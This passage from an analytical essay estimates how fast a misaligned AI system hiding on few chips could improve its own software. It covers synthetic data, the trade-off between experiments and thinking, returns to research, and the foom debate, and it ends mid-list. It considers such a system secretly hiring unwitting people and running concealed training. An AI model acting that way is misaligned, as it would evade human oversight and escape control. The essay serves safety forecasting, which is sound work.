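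Anyone can download the datasets that Patel and Han used, so a misaligned system would have this improvement from the start. Improving on these datasets would be harder, because most of them are different selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Companies can pay experts to write new material, but a system in hiding would find this difficult.

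The AI could write synthetic training data itself. By the earlier estimate for GPT-OSS-120B, one server produces about 1.4 trillion tokens a year. A year of training on the same server would suit a model with 29 billion weights trained on about 580 billion tokens, which the server could generate in five months if it did nothing else. Producing enough text is therefore feasible even on very little hardware, but it is much less certain that the text would improve the model. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data.

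Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error, training on different selections and comparing the results. One server could run more than 25 such trials a day at 1e19 FLOP each. But if filtering stops helping as models grow, the data that does best in those trials could be the wrong choice for a training run a thousand times as large.

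## Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

A system with few chips could think at length about every experiment it ran. A trial of 1e19 FLOP would take half of a server's chips a little under two hours. In that time, the other half could generate about 140 million tokens to analyse past results and plan the next trial, based on the earlier estimate for GPT-OSS-120B. How much this would help depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, and AI companies spend heavily on experiments.

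### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this, the 10% mentioned earlier, paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The estimate relies partly on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

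Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of FLOP may be smaller than their share of spending.

The most detailed figures are for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings, took 82.2% of the project's 8.34 million H100-hours. Development's share was 68.5% for pretraining and over 91% for every stage of post-training. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports a more lopsided split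 for Moshi, a speech model, with less than 4% of the compute going to training the final models and 71% to designing the network and tuning its settings.

With 1,000 H100s, a system could repeat all of Olmo 3's H100 work in just under a year, or only the final runs in two months. On a single server, all of it would take 119 years and the final runs alone would take 21. These times exclude generating the synthetic data, which the institute did on a separate supercomputer.

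Companies evidently think experiments are worth paying for, but they might manage with fewer. A company with plenty of chips may test ten ideas when careful thought would have ruled out nine.

### A ceiling on what thinking can do

Economists often use the following formula to describe how two inputs combine:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is the amount of thinking, and F is research effort. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on experiments, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, a common measure of this, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, a unit of thinking always replaces the same amount of experiment compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), so more thinking always helps, though by less and less. If ρ is negative, F can never rise above γ^(1/ρ) × K, however much thinking is added.

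A simple example shows where such a ceiling might come from. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a researcher with no judgement has to test all 20 to find it. Good judgement might cut that to five tests, and perfect judgement would cut it to one, but that one test would still have to be run. Even perfect judgement would therefore speed up the research only 20-fold, unless the ideas themselves got better.

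Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the formula to AI research, setting γ to 0.5 and treating F as the pace of progress. The table shows how much faster a laboratory would progress if it did more thinking with the same experiment compute.

| Amount of thinking | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
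| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of ρ in the last column is close to an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Epoch researchers have used that estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the original pace.

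For a small system, the ceiling is much lower in absolute terms because it is proportional to K. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and the system has a thousandth of a laboratory's experiment compute. Even with unlimited thinking, it would progress at 32/1,000, or about 3%, of the laboratory's original pace. At that pace, it would need 31 years to match one year of the laboratory's progress. Forethought doesn't make this calculation, but it follows from the formula.

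The system would start far below that ceiling, at 0.1% of the laboratory's pace, because it would also have only a thousandth of the laboratory's chips for thinking. If its thinking became 1,000 times as productive per chip, its pace would rise to about 1% of the laboratory's. At that point it would do best to use about three-quarters of its chips for experiments instead of half.

The ceiling also depends heavily on γ. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget well, buying 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, γ is about 0.67, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 7.6. The small system could then reach at most 0.8% of the laboratory's original pace.

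We can learn about γ from spending shares, but not about ρ. A company that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute might find experiments easy or almost impossible to replace. To find out which, we need to see what companies do when the price or amount of one input changes.

### Estimates from company behaviour

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If compute can easily replace researchers' work, the companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. For example, when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company should use 41% more compute per employee if the elasticity is 0.5, and six times as much if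 it is 2.58.

The raw-compute model uses total research compute as the experimental input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute thinking for compute. But this estimate has strange implications for a very small system. With γ at 0.5, a laboratory that kept all its researchers and lost 99.9% of its experiment compute would still produce about a third as much research effort, and giving up experiments altogether would hardly reduce that further. Even if 2.58 is right for the changes these companies went through, it probably doesn't hold for such a large cut in compute.

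In their frontier-experiments model, they instead count how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

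The two models give opposite answers because one uses the price of raw compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the frontier. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute. An experiment near the frontier then costs ten times as much. If companies buy much more compute per employee, the raw-compute model treats this as switching to a cheaper input. In the frontier-experiments model, the same purchases mean that companies kept paying for something that had become more expensive, presumably because they can't do without it.

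Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute model were correct, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Both models could be wrong, so this doesn't show that the frontier-experiments model is right.

The paper also has little data. It reports 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years it lists add up to 25. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in the same year, everything other than final training runs took about nine times as much compute as the final runs, which is 27 times the assumed ratio.

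Part of the conflict comes from how people use the word "training". OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, but Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million to final training runs, so most of the money must have gone to something else. Whitfill and Wu apply the one-third ratio to the compute used for published models, which probably makes their figures for research compute much too low.

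If the figures were too low by the same factor every year, the estimates wouldn't change, because they depend on changes over time. A change in the ratio of development compute to final-run compute would be a bigger problem, and there is some evidence that this ratio can change quickly. Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half the compute for their earlier models and 82% for Olmo 3, which means the ratio rose from about 1 to 4.6.

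The frontier-experiments model is especially vulnerable to this. Dividing research compute by training compute gives the number of full-sized experiments a company could run, and Whitfill and Wu's assumption fixes that number at one-third every year. Their data therefore can't show how companies respond when it changes. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The raw-compute estimate depends considerably on the method. It falls to 1.49 if the data begin in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute is priced differently. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a high one of about 325 times the original pace if γ is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

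In Whitfill and Wu's model, the pace of progress is proportional to F^λ, where λ is at most 1 because many researchers working at once may duplicate each other's work. The 3% ceiling calculated above assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the small system could reach 18% of the laboratory's original pace, because the square root of 0.032 is about 0.18. Whitfill and Wu don't estimate λ, so we don't know how much duplication reduces a laboratory's advantage.

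### Which frontier?

In the frontier-experiments model, the number of useful experiments depends on the size of the model a developer wants to improve. The table below assumes that each developer uses half its chips for experiments and that each experiment uses 1% of the compute of the training run it is meant to improve. The laboratory has 870,000 H100-equivalents, the number estimated earlier for OpenAI's researchers.

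| Developer | Training run it can manage (FLOP) | Experiments a year at 1% of that run | Experiments a year at 1% of a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 5e26 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1e24 | 625 | about 1 |
| 8 H100s | 1e22 | 500 | 1 every 100 years |

A small system could therefore study a model almost as thoroughly as a laboratory studies frontier models, as long as it could train that model itself. But it could run hardly any experiments on improving a frontier model, and under this model of research no amount of thinking would make up for that.

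A 1e24 FLOP training run would match stolen frontier weights trained with 5e26 FLOP only if the system's methods were 500 times as efficient as the laboratory's.

It could instead run post-training experiments on its own weights, but these can take a lot of compute too. The final stages of post-training for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 97,000 H100-hours, according to Morrison and colleagues. That would take 1,000 chips four days and one server more than 16 months. The corresponding stages for the version that answers without long reasoning took about 7,100 H100-hours, or 37 days on one server. A system with one server would have to judge most changes from much shorter runs.

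### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Forethought argues that evidence from other industries makes experiments look harder to replace than they are, partly because the usual studies compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by only about a factor of two. In the first two columns of the earlier table, doubling the amount of thinking speeds up progress by factors of 1.41 and 1.40. No realistic study could detect the difference, yet the first column has no ceiling and the second has a ceiling of 32. This is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings, but it isn't positive evidence for a high one.

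Studies over longer periods also tend to find that one input can replace another more easily. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff may not have enough machines, but after some years it might find a process that needs fewer machines per worker. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

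In the extreme case, an AI could replace experiments completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in its written reasoning. Forethought offers this only as a toy example, and it works especially badly for a system with few chips, because the AI's thinking runs on the same scarce hardware as its experiments. A model with 5 billion active weights uses about 1e10 FLOP to write a single token, so working out one multiplication in words would take at least ten billion times as much compute as doing it directly on the chip.

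Most economic studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. These were guesses, and the researchers presumably had their companies' large clusters in mind.

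In Prime Intellect's speedrun, the more capable models made several times as much progress on the same hardware, which is some evidence that ability matters. But they did so partly by handling their many short tests more carefully. This suggests that skill makes experiments more productive, but it is weaker evidence that skill can replace them.

Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible. With ρ at −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought thinks they could surely achieve more than a tenfold speedup by finding better ideas, running smaller experiments and improving every part of the software. It concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but recognises that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

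### Getting more from each chip

Forethought argues in part that experiments could become fewer, smaller or more efficient. The most direct way to need fewer is to choose them better. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that models' judgement is improving, but we can't infer from a 64% win rate how many experiments better decisions would save.

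Researchers can also stop bad experiments early. In the example with 20 ideas, a researcher who abandoned each failure after a tenth of its run would use the equivalent of 2.9 full runs instead of 20. If better judgement reduced the number of tests to five, the total would fall to 1.4 runs. Further savings would be small because the successful idea still needs a full run. Early stopping also risks rejecting methods that help only in longer or larger runs, as described earlier.

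Using smaller models reduces the compute needed for every test, including the successful one. As the previous sections showed, this works well for some methods and badly for others. Thinking could help a researcher notice which methods are likely to behave differently at a larger scale. It helps less with random variation between runs. Even a clever researcher needs many runs to detect a small improvement, unless a better design makes the comparison less noisy.

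Experiments may also need less compute as algorithms improve. Forethought argues that research needs experiments, not compute as such. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This also raises the ceiling, which depends on the number of experiments.

A sceptic might answer that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that better algorithms don't let them run more of these. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their frontier-experiments model. Better algorithms make experiments and the largest training runs more powerful by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

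A small system could avoid this problem by aiming for a fixed level of ability. If it could initially run a thousandth as many experiments as a laboratory, ten doublings of efficiency would let it run as many at that level as the laboratory could at first. But it would have to achieve most of those doublings while experiments were still scarce, and each might be harder to achieve than the last.

Faster inference could provide some of the necessary savings. When Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model was trained, generating its attempts at problems took 87% of the energy used in the final post-training stages, and the chips that updated the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time. If a system found a way to generate text twice as fast on the same chips, it could think twice as much and run this kind of experiment with little more than half the compute.

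Forethought argues from history that companies already manage with fewer large experiments. Progress hasn't slowed even though the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen. The number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If the same happened inside individual companies, Whitfill and Wu were also wrong to assume that the number of near-frontier experiments at each company stayed constant.

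But total compute was growing throughout this period, so researchers could run more and more experiments of intermediate size. It is still growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. This history is therefore evidence that many smaller experiments can replace a few very large ones. It includes no period in which leading developers kept making progress with a fixed amount of compute, let alone a small one.

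Finally, Forethought points out that AI can improve in several ways, and a shortage of experiments may not limit all of them equally. If better scaffolds or self-generated training data could improve a system enough, stalled research on new network designs wouldn't matter. A small system could start by improving its scaffold, but nobody has shown that such methods can improve a system that far.

Based on these arguments, Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. It expects compute to matter little in the early stages and much more later. Even if the early stages went equally well for a system with a thousandth of the chips, they could take hundreds of times as long.

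### Testing it directly

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would do more to settle this debate than further modelling. They suggested giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how much they achieved. They also proposed testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, but noted that a test at the frontier would need a frontier-sized cluster.

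In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for similar data. They would like companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets, and suggest using AI labour to make this cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

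The survey would be easy to run but couldn't locate a ceiling, because doubling the amount of thinking has almost the same effect whether the ceiling is 6, 32 or infinite (see the earlier table). To tell these ceilings apart, an experiment would have to vary the amount of thinking by a factor of about 100, where the predicted speedups are 3.9, 6 and 10 times respectively. A company could do this by giving an AI agent 100 times as many tokens, though it couldn't easily give a team 100 times as many people.

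As AI thinking gets cheaper, how companies divide their compute between thinking and experiments may also become informative. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI evidently found this a good use of chips that could have run experiments. But the starting share may have been tiny, and OpenAI was acquiring more chips at the same time, so it may not have given up any experiments.

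METR has proposed comparing human and AI researchers by their total cost, including labour, tokens and experiment compute. The aim is to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. To find out whether thinking can replace experiments, researchers would also have to vary how the agents split their budget between tokens and experiments.

AI4AI-Bench comes close to such a test, because its agents had the same time and hardware at every level of reasoning effort. On average, they made no progress at the lowest level and some progress at the highest. But the benchmark didn't vary experiment compute, so we can't tell how much additional hardware would have produced the same gain.

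## Would the improvements feed on themselves?

When a system makes its software more efficient, it gets more thinking from the same chips and can use it to look for the next improvement. But the next improvement is usually harder to find, so progress could speed up or slow down.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month between them. The table continues the example for two cases.

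| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, case 1 | Time, case 1 | Papers needed, case 2 | Time, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

In case 1, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, but there are only twice as many AIs to write them, so each doubling takes longer. In case 2, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, so each is faster than the last. The doubling times in case 2 add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would become infinite. Real software has limits, so progress would slow down before then.

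### The growth equation

Economists express the same idea with an equation for how fast efficiency rises:

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a given effort always raises efficiency by the same percentage, and if φ is lower, each further percentage point takes more effort. As before, λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

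If AI does all the research, R = A × K, where K is now all the compute the system has. The equation becomes

Ȧ = θ × K^λ × A^(φ+λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × K^λ × A^(φ+λ−1). This rate rises with A if φ + λ is greater than 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7%. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling lowers it by 7%.

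Researchers usually estimate one number, the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). This is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does, so both give the same condition for acceleration. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in case 1 and 1.7 in case 2. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

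### Fewer chips, slower progress

The condition for acceleration doesn't include K, but K affects how long everything takes. If φ + λ is greater than 1 and efficiency starts at A₀, solving the equation gives the time until efficiency becomes infinite:

T = 1 / [(φ + λ − 1) × θ × K^λ × A₀^(φ+λ−1)]

This time is proportional to 1/K^λ. With a thousandth of the compute, it is about 32 times as long if λ is 0.5 and 1,000 times as long if λ is 1. Every earlier stage takes longer by the same factor, and so does progress that fizzles. The table shows how long a small system would need to match one month of progress at a laboratory with 870,000 H100-equivalents.

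| Small system | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of the laboratory's compute | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 83 years |
| 8 H100s | 27 years | 88 years | 9,100 years |

These times follow from the equation and are not forecasts. They assume that both systems start with the same software, face the same θ, φ and λ, and get no ideas from outside.

They also assume that λ is the same for a small team as for a huge one. A million copies probably duplicate each other's work much more than a thousand do. If so, losing the first 90% of its chips might slow a laboratory only a little, while further cuts would slow it almost in proportion.

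The equation also sets no minimum on the amount of research. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. By the earlier estimate, one server could run several hundred copies of a small model. If each copy were a thousand times slower than an expert, the server would do less research than one expert.

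Research also depends on experiments, which need compute. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden combine thinking, L, and experiment compute, C. With their median values for the exponents, R = L^0.5 × C^0.5. This makes acceleration harder, because better software increases the amount of thinking but leaves experiment compute unchanged. The condition for acceleration becomes φ + 0.5λ > 1.

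A system with a thousandth of both inputs still has a thousandth of the research effort, so at their λ of 0.6 it would be about 63 times slower. But Davidson and Houlden use a slightly different formula for the initial speedup from automation, in which duplication reduces the returns only to thinking. By that formula, the small system would be about 250 times slower.

Some evidence suggests a smaller penalty. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews by the AI 2027 forecasting project, in which AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If two more tenfold cuts had the same effect, a researcher with a thousandth of the compute would still work at about a fifth of the usual pace. But the researchers were guessing about a much smaller cut, and a small AI system would also have far fewer copies doing research.

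### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
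| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give most weight to image recognition, where the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is especially rough. It compares a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm with 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Most of these figures measure only efficiency, but software progress also makes AI more capable, and post-training adds further gains. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1 to 4. They reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 for constant hardware, because researchers' compute was growing rapidly when they made the past progress.

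Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments. They begin with an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, then raise it to 2.8 for greater capability and to 4 for better post-training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods at larger, unexplored scales. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to fall as software improves. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

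Several of these steps are little more than informed guesses, and the resulting r is only slightly above 1. For a small system, the reduction from 3 to 1.7 may be too small, because so many researchers have already looked for methods at small scales. If correcting for this lowered r by another sixth, progress would no longer accelerate.

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen if AI fully automated research at an AI company. They assumed that each human researcher would be replaced by 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. It could then continue until efficiency had risen by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

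In about 60% of the simulations, the company made more than three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. Davidson and Houlden define a year of progress by the recent overall rate and assume that half of that progress came from growing compute, so three years of progress takes six years' worth of software improvements. They don't trust the exact numbers, but they think the results show that AI progress could easily become more than three times as fast.

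Davidson and Houlden assume that human researchers recently doubled software efficiency every three months. With the median speedup, the company's first doubling would take 11 days. A system with a thousandth of the company's chips would be 63 times slower, so its first doubling would take about two years. At first, it would improve its software only an eighth as fast as the human researchers did.

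With their median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. If software could improve without limit, the company would reach infinite efficiency in about 11 months and the small system in almost 60 years. A limit would end the acceleration earlier for both. In the meantime, the small system could improve much faster by adopting what other people published.

### Measuring the loop in today's laboratories

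Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI progress at companies is already sustaining its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a one-point increase in a model's score takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency.

They assume that r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Each extra point on the index must then make research at least 15% more productive for the improvements to feed on themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so this condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

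The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point even further below 15%. But the gain could have increased recently, which the average wouldn't show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

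The 9% figure measures how much AI helps people, so it doesn't directly apply to a system working alone. Another of their formulas is more useful for that case. They cite estimates implying that one extra point on the index has about the same effect as running 15 to 30% more copies. To find the effect on research effort, they multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI.

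Suppose a lone system does best by using half its compute for thinking and half for experiments. Each extra point would then raise its research effort by 7.5 to 15%, which at most just reaches the threshold for self-sustaining progress. If it needed no experiments, the gain would be 15 to 30%. So a lone system could be close to the threshold, and whether it gets past could depend on its need for experiments. This calculation assumes that r is 1, and the 15 to 30% comes from combining two older studies of different tasks and models.

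It also leaves out a second loop, in which capable AI finds ways to run on less compute and uses the compute it frees up for more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could cause acceleration when the main loop is too weak to do so alone. But METR's results on the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that the second loop is currently weak. An AI agent found improvements cheaply at first, then made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on thinking and experiments.

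A small system could reach a similar plateau within a week or two on an eight-chip server, which costs about $2,700 a week. More chips would get it there sooner but wouldn't help much afterwards. The result comes from a single run, and a more capable agent might keep improving for longer.

Progress may also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by 45%, but no further improvement to it can bring the reduction above 50%. AI research could speed up rapidly at first, then slow down once the other process used most of the compute.

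Even if the acceleration lasted, it might be limited to narrow optimisation tasks. A misaligned system could then become much better at making its software efficient while improving slowly at other things, such as persuading people or planning in unfamiliar situations.

### Research that still needs people

Most of these models treat AI research as a single kind of work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides it into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. Software progress increases both the share of tasks AI can do, which he calls capability, and the amount of work AI does per chip, which he calls efficiency.

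Each task is hard to replace with more of another, so the tasks that only people can do limit the total. If people supply an amount of labour L and AI can do a share a of the tasks, research effort can never exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort to about 370 times what the people could do alone if AI can do 90% of the tasks. At 99%, the ceiling is about 130,000 times.

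Progress accelerates only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Without more capability, the tasks that humans still do eventually limit the pace. As AI takes on more tasks, it also has to become more efficient, or the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more of them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability and efficiency from past growth rates. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI succeeds at half the time. The baseline returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure is "not the probability" of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of the published evidence.

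If a system works alone, with no human researchers, L is zero, so the ceiling is zero even if AI can do 99.9% of the tasks. Taken literally, this means the system could do no research until it could do every task. This is an inference from the formula. Tadepalli assumes that some people are always involved and says his model is unsuitable for studying full automation.

In practice, the limit would be less strict. A system might hire people who didn't know what they were working for, or rely on published research for the parts it couldn't do. It might also do some tasks badly rather than not at all. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could carry out every step of a research project, but they abandoned good ideas after weak tests. In Tadepalli's model, doing a task badly counts as low efficiency, so a system like that could make progress but would waste a lot of compute.

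Once a system could do every task, only the efficiency condition would remain. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, but there are reasons to expect lower returns for a small system working alone.

He divides yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86). The estimates of efficiency growth from his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on the same scale. The highest is based on the fall in the cost of running open-weight models, much of which may come from distillation from larger models. A system working alone might have no larger model to learn from.

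The lowest estimate, 0.09 a year, comes from Gundlach and colleagues and counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. It implies returns of about 0.1, which is probably too pessimistic, since a small developer also gained from the Transformer. Forethought estimates that training efficiency doubles every 13 months when training runs are held at 1e18 FLOP. That is a rate of about 0.64 a year and implies returns of 0.74. This suggests that progress on small fixed hardware would slow down, although Tadepalli is mainly interested in the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

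Tadepalli may also underestimate the growth in research effort, because he counts only staff. If he used the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and experiment compute, the baseline would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. His model omits experiment and training compute, and he describes experiment compute as one of the biggest possible bottlenecks.

### When better algorithms need more compute

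A better training method helps only after the system has trained a new model with it. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an intelligence explosion at a laboratory but not prevent it. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, they could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. As long as each run was shorter than the last, progress could keep accelerating.

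An AI with modest compute would start with much longer training runs. If it had taken as much compute to train as Grok 4, repeating that training on 1,000 H100s would take 40 years. It would have to make training 80 times as efficient to cut that to six months, and the resulting model would be no better than the one it already had. Until then, it could speed up its research only through its scaffold, fine-tuning and faster inference. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent with a better scaffold was also better at improving scaffolds, and found no measurable difference in the final results.

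Training compute can also put a ceiling on progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Until A reaches T, doubling A doubles capability. After that, better algorithms make no difference until the developer gets more compute, and capability stays at T². A system with a thousandth of a laboratory's training compute would stop at a millionth of the laboratory's maximum. In this example, unlike in the simple growth equation, the amount of compute determines how far an acceleration can go as well as how long it takes.

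The example assumes that new algorithms always need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that many past algorithms worked best at large scale because companies expected to keep scaling up and had little reason to look for other kinds. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute might develop algorithms that made better and better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

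## Could a new kind of algorithm make small hardware enough?

Most improvements described so far make existing kinds of neural network cheaper to train or run. Some researchers expect that a different kind of learning algorithm could match human abilities using very little hardware. If they are right, an AI with few chips might only need to discover such an algorithm.

This disagreement is older than today's language models. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". A later post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines foom as a rise from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours.

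### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using each improvement to help make the next. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, the reaction grows. He called this average k and used it as a metaphor for the returns to self-improvement.

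In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out immediately, with the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. An AI that improves by rewriting its software could finish a round quickly, while one that needs new chip factories would have to wait for them to be built.

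Yudkowsky's argument for very fast growth runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced large gains in intelligence without needing exponentially more selection for each one. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

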